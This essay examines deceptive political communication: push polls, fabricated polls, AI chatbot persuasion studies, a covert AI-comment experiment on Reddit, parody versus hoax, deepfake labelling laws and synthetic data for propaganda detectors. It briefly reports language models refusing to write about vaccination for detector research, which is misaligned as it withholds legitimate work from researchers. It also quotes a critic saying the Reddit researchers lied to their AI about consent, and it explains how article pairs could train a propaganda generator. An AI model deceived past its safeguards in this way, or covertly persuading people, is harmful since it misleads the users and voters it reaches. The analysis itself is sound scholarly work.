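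Maine's law is narrower. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes*, a survey is a push poll only if, among other things, the pollster doesn't collect or tabulate the results and asks about a candidate on the basis of an untrue statement. A true but damaging claim could go out in 40,000 calls without meeting that definition. One bill would have widened it by changing an "and" to an "or". The Maine Legislature's summary of the bill lists the existing law's five conditions, one of which is that the caller picks respondents from a list by demographic or political characteristics. If that condition had become enough by itself, the law would have covered any firm that sampled likely voters from a voter file.

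Another Maine bill would have made research callers name their sponsor at the start of any call that mentioned a candidate shortly before an election. The Insights Association's *Push Poll Bill in Maine Gets Fixed* says that legislators changed the bill after pollsters testified that it would bias their results.

### The Trump campaign's survey

In February 2017 the Trump campaign circulated a web survey called the "Mainstream Media Accountability Survey", which asked for donations at the end. In a statement on the survey, AAPOR (2017) strongly condemned "frugging", or fundraising under the guise of research.

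Naming the sponsor was no defence here, because AAPOR objected to the request for money. Such requests exploit the same goodwill that push polls exploit. AAPOR's *Condemned Survey Practices* rules them out, along with selling under the guise of a survey and presenting a poll that people choose to join as if it represented the public.

AAPOR's rule would apply even if the campaign wanted the answers as well as the money, because it bars asking the public for contributions as part of a research process, whatever happens to the answers. The rule seems right. If Yes on K ends a real message test by asking for $20, respondents have reason to wonder whether the questions were meant to make them more willing to give, and the committee can't easily prove otherwise.

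### Fake polls as "social experiments"

In August 2026 an organisation called Median Strategies published at least three fabricated election polls. One gave Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, a lead of about 12 points, and her campaign shared it as a sign of momentum. According to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), Median then admitted making up the polls and described itself as a "short-term social experiment" on how polling claims spread without checks. It didn't say who had run the experiment or why. According to CPS Blog, a University of Michigan site, The Guardian traced the scheme to one person.

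AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and pointed out that "no individuals responded to survey questions". The fabricated polls misled people who read the results, but they were not push polls, because they had no respondents to persuade.

Researchers could study how fake polls spread, but before releasing the first one they would need a plan for what to measure and when to reveal the truth. An ethics committee would probably also ask why they needed a live election when they could invent a race in a fictional state and recruit volunteers to read about it. Median gave no sign of having done any of this.

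In October a second firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted inventing most of its results and gave a similar explanation. In a statement quoted in PJ Media's *A Pollster Just Admitted Faking Its Numbers, and The Fallout Is Huge!* (2026), it described a hypothesis about how easily "an entirely fabricated polling firm" could gain a following. But Wedgewood had taken money from donors for polls. It confessed on the same day that FiftyPlusOne, a site that collects polls, asked it to comment on an investigation due out the next morning. Cooper Burton, a data scientist at FiftyPlusOne, called the statement "just an attempt to save face".

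Wedgewood was better prepared than Median. Median wouldn't answer basic questions, so FiftyPlusOne and the New York Times had left its polls out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne told AP at the time that a faker might one day come up with plausible answers. Outlook India's *Fake US Midterm Polls Scandal Raises Media Credibility Concerns* reports that Wedgewood did so, giving names, a method and a source of funding, and that the Times listed 15 of its polls before removing them.

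Wedgewood was caught after it sent FiftyPlusOne a raw data file of supposed answers. According to UA.News' *Wedgewood Polls admits fabricating US polling data*, FiftyPlusOne noticed inconsistencies in the data and in the technical identifiers for each response. Recorded answers are therefore better evidence than a description of the method, if somebody examines them.

The poll may have done considerable harm. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, said that the Wedgewood poll showing her in single digits hurt her fundraising, demoralised her volunteers and led reporters to ask if she would withdraw. She suspended her campaign in July. Nobody knows how much the poll contributed to her decision, but she had never agreed to be part of an experiment. UA.News adds that no US law directly makes fake polls a crime.

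### Consent and debriefing in persuasion research

To measure persuasion, academic researchers have to persuade people, and some of the effects last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants rated political statements before and after talking to a chatbot, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

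Researchers ran similar experiments before real elections. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot ahead of the 2024 vote moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. About one American participant in 25 changed their stated voting intention. These shifts are larger than many push polls could produce, and the researchers' good intentions don't reduce them.

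Researchers usually address this concern with informed consent, which means telling people what a study involves before they agree to take part, and debriefing, which means explaining afterwards what was held back. The researchers in the election studies told participants beforehand that they would be talking to AI.

Telling people more than that may not ruin the results. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories. In one version, the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. That fall was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than in the standard version, with a plausible range from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. The warning may have weakened the effect somewhat, but probably left most of it intact. The experiment is weaker evidence about naming a client in a political poll,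 where the name can affect who stays on the line as well as what they answer.

Some research questions require concealment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people debated with a chatbot in virtual reality while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. The experimenter told them about the sensing only before the third of four conversations, because the study tested whether knowing about it made a difference. The participants gave informed consent, a university ethics committee had approved the plan, and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards.

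Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which researchers went further and falsely told some participants that their conversation partner was human, when a language model wrote every reply. Participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to AI, and were more persuaded as a result. It is hard to see how anyone could isolate the effect of what participants believe about their partner without misleading some of them. The topics included whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, so a participant who changed sides had little to lose.

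False claims about the world need more care. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had chatbots that were allowed to lie argue for or against conspiracy theories. The chatbots that argued for a theory raised belief in it substantially, and participants rated them as more informative than the ones that argued against. Later corrections reversed the effect, which is good evidence that debriefing can work. There is also a reason to make it compulsory, since participants who enjoyed a misleading conversation may not look for the truth themselves.

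### The Zurich experiment and the eight-week experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. Over four months they posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second model guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts to personalise the replies.

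The forum's rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. The researchers replied that the study was low-risk and that its benefits "substantially outweigh its risks" because it could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI.

The researchers very likely did want the data. They had a research question and a draft paper, and Median Strategies never showed as much. But an honest purpose did not make the experiment acceptable, because people who came to the forum to debate other people had not agreed to be research subjects, and a user who confided in a supposed assault survivor was deceived about something that mattered.

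The ethics review didn't prevent this. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, although it had given the principal investigator a warning. According to iAfrica, the committee had advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible". The university told 404 Media that such advice was not legally binding, as reported in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. It promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. iAfrica also quotes a critic who said the researchers had "to lie to the AI about consent", a false assurance that a model would have had trouble checking.

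Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also studied hidden persuasion, but with enrolled participants. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

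The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 10 people compared with 220. On these figures, the hidden arguments changed people's politics much less, so persuasive power can't be the main objection to concealment.

It depends on what participants knew. The paper's abstract mentions neither consent nor debriefing, so it doesn't settle whether the experiment met the standard that the Zurich experiment missed. Participants presumably agreed to use a chatbot for a study, which the Reddit users never did. They could also have agreed in advance that the researchers might withhold some details. But the researchers couldn't have told them exactly what the chatbot would do without spoiling the experiment. Without a debriefing, those in the first group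 might never learn that the chatbot had argued against their views for eight weeks.

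## The view that open pretence is not deception: parody news and fiction

On the open-pretence view, parody news and fiction are honest because the writer only pretends to report something and expects the audience to know it. A comedian can therefore write that the council has voted to charge residents for rain, when no such vote took place, without deceiving anybody. A reader who falls for the story usually finds out within a few sentences, as the comedian intends. By contrast, people in a concealed experiment have to wait for a debriefing, and a hoaxer hopes that nobody ever finds out.

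### Assertion and pretence

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something you believe to be false. Many add that the liar must also want the listener to believe it. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead is not asserting it and does not want the audience to believe it.

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the American philosopher of language John Searle explained what actors and novelists do instead. He compared a passage from an Iris Murdoch novel, about a young officer in a Dublin garden, with a New York Times report about officials rejecting one of President Nixon's tax ideas. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes. She should believe it and have evidence to offer if challenged. Murdoch's sentences have the same grammar, but she takes on none of these commitments, so nobody could fault her by showing that the officer never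 existed.

On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to assert things, under conventions her readers share. A novelist sets aside the ordinary commitments of assertion with the reader's knowledge, whereas a liar breaks them in secret. Searle argued that the author's intention, not the wording, therefore makes a text fiction. For example, the same 200 words about a poisoned reservoir can be a novelist's pretence or a hoaxer's lie. This fits the fact that neither news layout nor falsehood separates honest requests from deceptive ones.

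Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), objected that an author's pretending is not what makes something fiction. If cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story, people could enjoy it as fiction even though nobody had pretended to assert anything. Walton concluded that fiction is whatever has the function of prompting people to imagine things, and that this function can vary between communities, so a myth might be history for one society and fiction for a later one.

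The disagreement matters when someone other than the author reuses a text. If someone copies the reservoir report out of a novel and posts it as news in a neighbourhood group, then on Searle's account the person posting is the liar, because they asserted what the novelist only pretended to assert. Walton's account better explains the danger. Readers use the group's posts to learn what is happening nearby, so they will use this one the same way, whatever the novelist intended.

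A defender of the open-pretence view also has to claim both that the writer isn't lying and that the writer isn't trying to mislead readers about what kind of text they are reading. The second claim is needed because the Riverbend Lantern, the invented newspaper that Yes on K might set up, could deceive readers with true sentences alone.

### What parody claims and fiction does not

A parody makes a real point about a real target. The rain story suggests that this council would charge for anything, and a councillor could reasonably object to that, even though nobody is seriously claiming that anyone will get a bill for rain. Searle accepted that a writer could convey a serious message through pretended assertions. The novelist's report makes no comparable point, because it describes a reservoir that exists only in the story, though the novel as a whole may have a message about water companies.

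Open pretence therefore excuses less in a parody than in a novel. It excuses the invented vote, but the parody's criticism can still be unfair, and the comedian is as responsible for that as a columnist would be.

It also does not reveal a hidden sponsor. If the No on K campaign secretly paid for the rain story, readers would get the joke and still not know that they were reading campaign material. They might well trust a comedian to mock whoever deserves it. The parody would then be disguised advocacy, even though nobody believed the story.

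### The Onion's case against labels

Anthony Novak, an amateur satirist, set up a Facebook page in the name of the police department of Parma, Ohio. According to Weintraub's *Area Man Defends the Rights of Satirists* (2022), its posts advertised a "Pedophile Reform event" and a scheme to starve homeless people into leaving the area. The police seized Novak's phone and laptop and arrested him for disrupting police functions.

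Novak won an acquittal and sued. ABA Journal's *Claiming to have 4.3 trillion readers, the Onion supports parodist* reports that he lost because a federal appeals court gave the police qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits over constitutional rights.

The Onion, a satirical newspaper, filed a brief in October 2022 asking the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The newspaper argued that parody works because readers first take it at face value, then notice something absurd, and get the point by seeing how little separates the imitation from the original. A warning at the top removes the first step and spoils the surprise. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, a 1729 essay recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, opens without such a warning.

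The Onion also argued that courts should ask what a reasonable reader would understand, because some people will believe anything. In 2012, for example, the website of China's People's Daily reported as fact The Onion's announcement that Kim Jong Un was the sexiest man alive. The brief was itself partly a parody, and called The Onion "the single most powerful and influential organization in human history" while making a serious legal argument.

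The argument is a convincing objection to a warning above the headline, but a weaker one to other signals. The Onion relies on one such signal, its name, which is so well known that most readers start out expecting a joke.

Novak had no such advantage, since his page used the police department's own name. He also deleted comments that pointed out the page was fake, and when the real department posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his own page. The appeals court thought officers could reasonably believe these acts were not parody. Copying the warning works fairly well as a joke, but deleting the comments is harder to defend because they could have helped readers who hadn't yet realized the page was fake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it never ruled on The Onion's argument.

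### The case for labels

Supporters of labels mainly worry about readers who never notice the absurdity. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes the video behind the best-known dispute. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published a fake campaign advertisement in which an altered version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put "PARODY" in the title, but Elon Musk left the word out when he shared the video on X the same day. Musk's post drew more than 100 million views.

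Gavin Newsom, California's governor, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". The state's lawyers later told the court that a voter who saw the video could have thought it was real. Legislators were also thinking of a more serious case, the robocalls that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and urged people not to vote.

Others argue that labels burden honest satirists very little. Danny de Gracia, a political scientist, supported a similar law in Hawaii. In a column quoted in The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*, de Gracia wrote that The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, "won't be seriously inconvenienced" by labelling AI fakes. In eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, defends labelling on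 the ground that Europeans have a right to know when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read.

Some platforms have adopted labels voluntarily. In 2014 Facebook tried adding "Satire" to links to The Onion's stories because users asked for a clearer way to recognise them. Since April 2025 X has required parody accounts to begin their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake". X has also sued to overturn one of California's laws, so it evidently objects more to state-imposed labels than to labelling itself.

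### Kohls v. Bonta

Newsom signed two laws on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. The first, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive digital media about candidates and elections when it was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in a result. It applied from 120 days before an election and, for some content, until 60 days after. Almost anyone who received the material could sue. The law allowed parody only if it was labelled as media that "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

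The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Suppose the largest caption in a video is a 12-character slogan that stretches across the screen. At that size, the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" needs six lines. If each line takes up an eighth of the screen's height, the label covers three-quarters of the picture.

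Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He wrote that the label would cover the whole frame of Kohls's video and leave it "almost unviewable". But he also wrote that labelling requirements might be constitutional if they were narrow enough, and he left in force one that required audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

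The final ruling was harsher, and it also struck down the audio rule. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody or satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the font-size rule and keep the rest of the label. Mendez refused because the state would then be requiring labels on jokes while more harmful fakes, made to deceive, might carry none.

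California itself made an argument close to the open-pretence view. It said that the law didn't threaten the plaintiffs, because parody does not claim to be an authentic record of anything. The satirists replied that the law did cover them, and the court agreed, partly because ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones. When Mendez asked whether the Harris video itself broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position. The court found the law too vague as well as too broad.

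The satirists' success therefore shows that American law can protect a parody even when some people miss the joke, not that everybody recognises parody.

Mendez preferred correction to labels. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system through which X users add context to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. California's expert answered that political deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Grok's replies about Entorno Diario did not identify its hidden sponsor, but a parody video is an easier case because a fact-check is enough to tell a reader whether Harris really said those words.

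In the order, the court also suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Strictness seems sensible here, because a joke telling opponents of Measure K to vote on Wednesday could lead someone to miss the election even if most readers laughed.

The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. It was still in place in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). The second California law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025. The case timeline in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), written by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs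 up to March 2026 but no decision.

A third law, AB 2355, requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements. If Yes on K made an AI parody of its opponents in California, it would have to disclose the AI, but a supporter acting alone would not. In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, individual supporters of Spencer Pratt made videos showing him as a Jedi and Batman, and the law didn't apply to those videos.

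A federal judge blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026, partly because the disclaimer it required would have changed the message of the satire. Arizona requires labels on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, but exempts satire and parody. The exemption protects comedians, but courts have to decide what qualifies, and hoaxers have an incentive to claim that their work does.

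### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines deep fakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure need only be made in an appropriate way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work.

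In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "evidently" strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to its audience. It suggests checking whether the style is typical of satire (irony or exaggeration, for example), whether people associate the place of publication with jokes, and what the audience expects. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

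The lighter rule is awkward for The Onion's kind of humour because it helps most with jokes that nobody could mistake for news. A deadpan video that fools viewers for ten seconds may need the full label, which would probably spoil the joke. A video that no foreseeable viewer would take for real, such as the guidelines' example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, may not count as a deep fake at all.

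Written parody falls under a different rule, which does not treat satire more lightly. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, this rule does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels. Whether it covers the rain story is less clear, because "informing" includes communicating opinions, and local politics is a matter of public interest.

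A comedian who edited an AI draft and published it under their own name would probably qualify for the exception. But the guidelines treat fact-checking as a minimum part of the review, which is an odd requirement for a parody story about umbrella fees.

Readers also learn less from the label on a written story than on a video. If a clip of a politician speaking is labelled "AI-generated", the politician very probably never said those words. A written report about water rationing with the same label could still be true, since newspapers use AI for accurate stories too.

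These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* were still awaiting translation and formal adoption, according to a Commission communication (European Commission, 2026). By 5 November, their web page offered versions in several languages, including Slovak and Swedish. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also promise to disclose satirical and fictional deep fakes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

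### Satire notices in small print

Some sites call themselves satire in a footer or on an "about" page and earn money from readers who never look there. Paul Horner ran one at abcnews.com.co, an address that imitated ABC News. He told the Washington Post in 2016 that he made about $10,000 a month from advertising. Donald Trump's campaign manager shared as fact Horner's invented story about a protester who was paid $3,500 to demonstrate against Trump.

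Such a notice is easy to judge if the only question is whether readers will see it. The European guidelines reject disclosures that people can easily overlook, such as those buried in menus or terms of use. The FTC's warning about captions also applies to Horner's imitation of ABC News.

The case of Christopher Blair, a liberal from Maine, is harder because his disclaimers were not especially well hidden. He ran a Facebook page, America's Last Line of Defense, that published invented stories designed to outrage conservatives. In a Washington Post profile (2018), Eli Saslow counted 14 disclaimers, including "Nothing on this page is real". In one story, Barack Obama dodged the Vietnam draft at the age of nine. Thousands of people shared posts like this, most without realising they were satire.

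Blair's readers included fellow liberals, who knew that the stories were false and enjoyed watching people fall for them, and conservatives who believed the stories and shared them. That sharing brought in the visitors who saw the advertisements. The stories were open pretence to the liberals, but to these conservatives they were false news with a disclaimer somewhere else.

A writer who depends on readers staying fooled can't reasonably claim that the pretence is open, even with 14 disclaimers. If every reader had understood at once, people would have had little reason to share Horner's stories, and he would probably have lost most of his income. Blair's liberal followers would have had nobody to laugh at. The Onion has a much better claim, even though it puts no warning above its stories, because it might lose only a moment of surprise.

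A writer's response to confused readers is a better guide to deception than motive, since an honest comedian also earns more when a confused reader shares a joke. A comedian who sees people panicking over a story can correct them in the comments. Someone who reposts it with "Share if you're outraged!" wants the confusion to continue.

### From the rain story to a hoax

Suppose the comedian publishes this on the Riverbend Drip, a local comedy site:

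> **Council Votes to Charge Residents for Rain**
>
> *Satire. By Misty Gutters*
>
> The city council voted 6–1 on Tuesday to bill households for rain that falls on their property. "People have been getting this stuff free for years," said Water Commissioner Lou Puddle. Residents who carry umbrellas will pay a diversion fee.

The label, the venue, the byline, the invented names and the absurdity of the story all help readers recognise the pretence. The table removes these cues one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

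| Removed | What readers now see | How open the pretence still is |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The story on the Drip without the word "Satire" | Regular readers lose almost nothing |
| Venue | The text pasted into a neighbourhood group | Readers have to recognise the joke from the text alone |
| Byline | "Staff reporter" instead of Misty Gutters | One joke fewer, and it now looks more like a newspaper story |
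| Invented names | The real water commissioner's name beside the made-up quotation | Only the absurdity is left, and a real person appears to have said something foolish |
| Absurdity | "The council voted in secret on Tuesday to limit each household to 50 gallons of water a day" | None, so this is a hoax |

The label and the venue are the easiest to lose, because they are outside the story and anyone who copies the text can leave them out. Absurdity is harder to remove, because someone would have to rewrite the story, and the result would clearly be a different story.

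However, whether a story seems absurd depends on what readers know. In 2012 Maryland required its largest counties and the city of Baltimore to charge a fee for managing stormwater, which opponents called the "rain tax". A reader there might find the rain story's headline plausible. A headline about the umbrella fee would work better for that audience and for people who see only the headline in a feed.

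Replacing the invented names with real ones matters more than its place in the table suggests. While the names are invented, the worst likely outcome is that somebody believes a silly bill exists. Once they are real, an official has to deny a quotation, and may have grounds to sue if readers could take it as genuine. Satirists routinely invent quotations for real politicians, so this isn't dishonest in itself, but the other signals that the piece is satire have to be stronger.

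The order of removal also matters. If the comedian starts by replacing rain with rationing, the result is a believable story on a comedy site, with a joke byline and the label "Satire". It's a poor joke, but readers of the Drip would probably still understand that it was invented. It would become a hoax as soon as somebody copied the text without its label and changed the names, so a comedian who wants to write something that plausible should be much more careful with everything around it.

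### The poisoned reservoir

The novelist can't make a fictional news report absurd, because the heroine has to believe it. The report might begin, "Officials in Port Ansel warned residents last night not to drink tap water after tests found arsenic in the Calder Reservoir." It needs an ordinary byline and a sober tone. The novel's readers aren't misled, since they have seen the cover and met the heroine. If the report is taken out of the novel, the invented place names are the only sign that it is fiction, and anyone could replace them with real ones in a few seconds.

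People sometimes present realistic fiction as real. In 2022 the Czech company Bohemia Interactive published advice on telling its military video game Arma 3 from real combat, because people kept posting clips of the game as footage of the war in Ukraine. The people who posted the clips as war footage deceived viewers, though the players who recorded them may have deceived nobody.

An audience can also miss the frame without anyone removing it. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* told of a Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. An announcer introduced it as a drama, but some listeners who tuned in late missed the introduction and were frightened, although later historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Under the European guidelines, a disclosure at the beginning of a deep fake isn't enough if people are likely to miss the beginning, and the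 maker should repeat it later where possible.

They are more lenient about copying. Makers deciding whether something is a deep fake don't have to consider how strangers might spread it beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. That seems fair for novels. A rule that held novelists responsible for every extract would make it hard to write a thriller containing a believable newspaper, police bulletin or letter from a bank.

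The novelist can still make the report harder to reuse, often in ways that improve the scene. The heroine could read it in pieces, interrupted by burning toast. The report could quote a character readers already know, or mention the flood from chapter two. It doesn't need a real telephone number or health agency.

All of this makes the text recognisable as part of a novel, though it wouldn't stop a determined hoaxer, who could write a similar report from scratch. A writer who wants only the report, complete and set in a real town, has given up nearly everything that made the pretence open, and would need to explain how this helps the novel.

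## The view that controlled use decides: synthetic examples for training detectors

A researcher building a pink-slime detector may want a complete, believable news story about Measure K that hides its sponsor, which a novelist would struggle to justify writing. A "Satire" label or a character called Commissioner Puddle would make the example unrealistic, because real pink slime has neither. On the controlled-use view, writing the story is honest as long as it goes into a training set and never reaches voters as news. Posting the same file in a neighbourhood group would make it disguised advocacy.

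### How builders train a detector

Building a detector starts with articles that people have sorted, for instance into propaganda and other news. The builder sets some aside for testing and feeds the rest to a language model, usually a small one that has already learned general patterns of English. For each article, the model outputs a probability p that it is propaganda. The training program computes a penalty, which is −log p for a propaganda article and −log(1 − p) for any other, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. If the model gives a propaganda article a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

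The model will use any pattern that lowers the penalty, including one the builder never noticed, because nothing in this procedure defines propaganda for it.

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained a propaganda detector this way. Their main source had 350 propaganda articles and only 13 others, so labelling everything propaganda would have been 96% accurate. To add more examples, they used a second collection, whose makers had labelled every article from a propaganda site as propaganda. Such sites also carry ordinary news, so three annotators reread 500 articles, and the researchers kept the 481 on which at least two annotators agreed. The combined set had 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. The detector had an F1 score of 98%.

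Even a score like that can mean many false alarms. If the test articles had the same mix as the whole set, the detector wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the honest ones. At that rate, if it screened 10,000 local articles, 100 of them propaganda, it would catch 98 of those and also flag about 267 honest articles. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

The researchers then prompted three language models to write propaganda and ran the detector on the results. It flagged 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. When they prompted the models for ordinary articles instead, it flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14% of Llama's and 25% of Mistral's. The detector's labels matched those of human annotators on 183 of 200 Llama articles, which is good for a detector whose training articles came from collections published in 2019.

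But this detector responds to rhetoric, such as appeals to fear, and has no information about who paid for an article. It could flag a signed Yes on K leaflet about burst pipes and might pass a calm story in the Riverbend Lantern.

### The case for writing fakes, and the worry about releasing them

Real deceptive articles are hard to collect. Huang and McKeown (2022) point out in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* that false stories often disappear soon after publication. An article from an unreliable site may also be true, so someone has to check every claim in it.

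Copyright is another obstacle, and it can affect the honest examples more than the deceptive ones. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) released 2,646 French articles from sites belonging to a pro-Russian influence campaign, but had to restrict access to the 2,385 newspaper articles used for comparison.

Synthetic examples avoid some of this work because their maker knows what is false in them. Huang and McKeown's program found the sentence most important to a summary of a genuine news report and replaced it with a plausible alternative. Another model discarded any replacement that followed from the original sentence, since it would not have been false. The program then added invented quotations from authorities to some articles and emotive wording to others. Crowd workers checked that the new sentences were inaccurate. The dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles,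 about half of them fake.

The paper's ethics statement makes a good case for the controlled-use view. It notes that the generator could produce false medical information or fabricated evidence, so the researchers released the articles and the detectors' code but withheld the generator. A fixed set of altered news stories is much less useful to a propagandist than a program that writes new ones. The statement lists training stronger detectors as an appropriate use and political campaigning as an inappropriate one.

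Critics can still object that any released dataset provides ready-made propaganda, with labels showing which articles to take. This objection is weak against PropaNews because its news is so old, and fairly weak against the French collection because those articles had already been online. It would be strong against 500 polished stories about Measure K that leaked a month before the vote, because someone could post them the same day.

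A dataset can also help build a propaganda generator. Jose and colleagues prepared pairs of articles on the same topic, one propagandistic and one not, and trained Llama 3.1 to prefer the second kind. When they asked the model for propaganda after training it with the best method, the detector flagged 10% of its articles, down from 77%. Anyone who swapped the labels could use the same pairs to train a model to prefer propaganda. The researchers offer the dataset only on request, for research and development.

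Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that keeping text generators private would leave little defence against attackers who built their own. They built Grover, an early model that wrote whole news articles from a headline, and released it to other researchers. People rated propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternative.

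Training the largest version of Grover cost about $25,000. Today a propagandist can download a far better text generator for free, so withholding a generator or a set of old articles prevents less than it used to. Withholding material that is local, timely and ready to post still makes sense.

### Whether synthetic examples improve detection

The controlled-use view justifies synthetic examples partly by their benefits, so it matters whether they help detectors catch real cases. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) used a small Llama model to change facts in articles about vaccination. They added the altered articles to a collection of about 2,500 real and fake articles and tested detectors on fake news that had not been generated for the study.

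| Synthetic share of the training data | F1 score of BERT, a widely used language model |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 10% | 78.9% |
| 20% | 73.4% |
| 30% | 43.2% |

The gain at 10% is small enough to be chance, but the losses at higher shares are too large for that. BERT again scored exactly 43.2% at 50% and 90%, which suggests it had started giving every article the same answer.

When the test set also included synthetic articles, another detector seemed to improve steadily, from 52.9% with no synthetic training data to 69.5% when synthetic articles made up 90% of it. A builder who had run only that test would have thought the synthetic training data was working very well.

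Some of the fakes were poor. One was supposed to claim that marijuana improves young people's thinking, but kept the original warning that the drug can harm thinking, along with a fact-checker's verdict of "Pants on Fire". Current models would make fewer such mistakes, so the experiment may understate what synthetic data can do now. The researchers also had fewer examples than they wanted because language models tended to refuse to write about vaccination. In an earlier project, models had refused to process news about the war in Syria.

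Training on PropaNews produced a better detector than training on Grover's articles, but both scored low. Huang and McKeown measured how often each detector ranked a fake article above an honest one, where guessing gives 50%. On human-written articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the PropaNews detector scored 65% and the Grover detector 58%. On articles from Snopes, another fact-checking site, the PropaNews detector scored only 53%. Adding more synthetic articles stopped helping at about five times the original amount.

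The largest improvement comes from the pink-slime study by Shahriar and colleagues. Retraining raised its detector's F1 score on AI-rewritten articles by about 26 points, to 75%, and lowered its score on the original articles by no more than 3 points. But all the honest local news in that experiment was written by humans, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise machine writing.

### A detector that learns the wrong thing

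Suppose the Measure K researcher has a language model write 500 stories for the Riverbend Lantern and collects 500 signed explainers that people wrote. A detector could sort all 1,000 correctly by recognising machine style and ignoring sponsorship. It would also get a perfect score on test articles from the same collection. Outside the collection, it would do this:

| | A person wrote it | A model wrote it |
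|---|---|---|
| Names its sponsor | Passes, correctly | Gets flagged, wrongly |
| Hides its sponsor | Passes, wrongly | Gets flagged, correctly |

With equal numbers of each, the detector would be right half the time, no better than chance. It would flag a Yes on K explainer that the committee drafted with an AI assistant and miss pink slime journalism written by a human freelancer.

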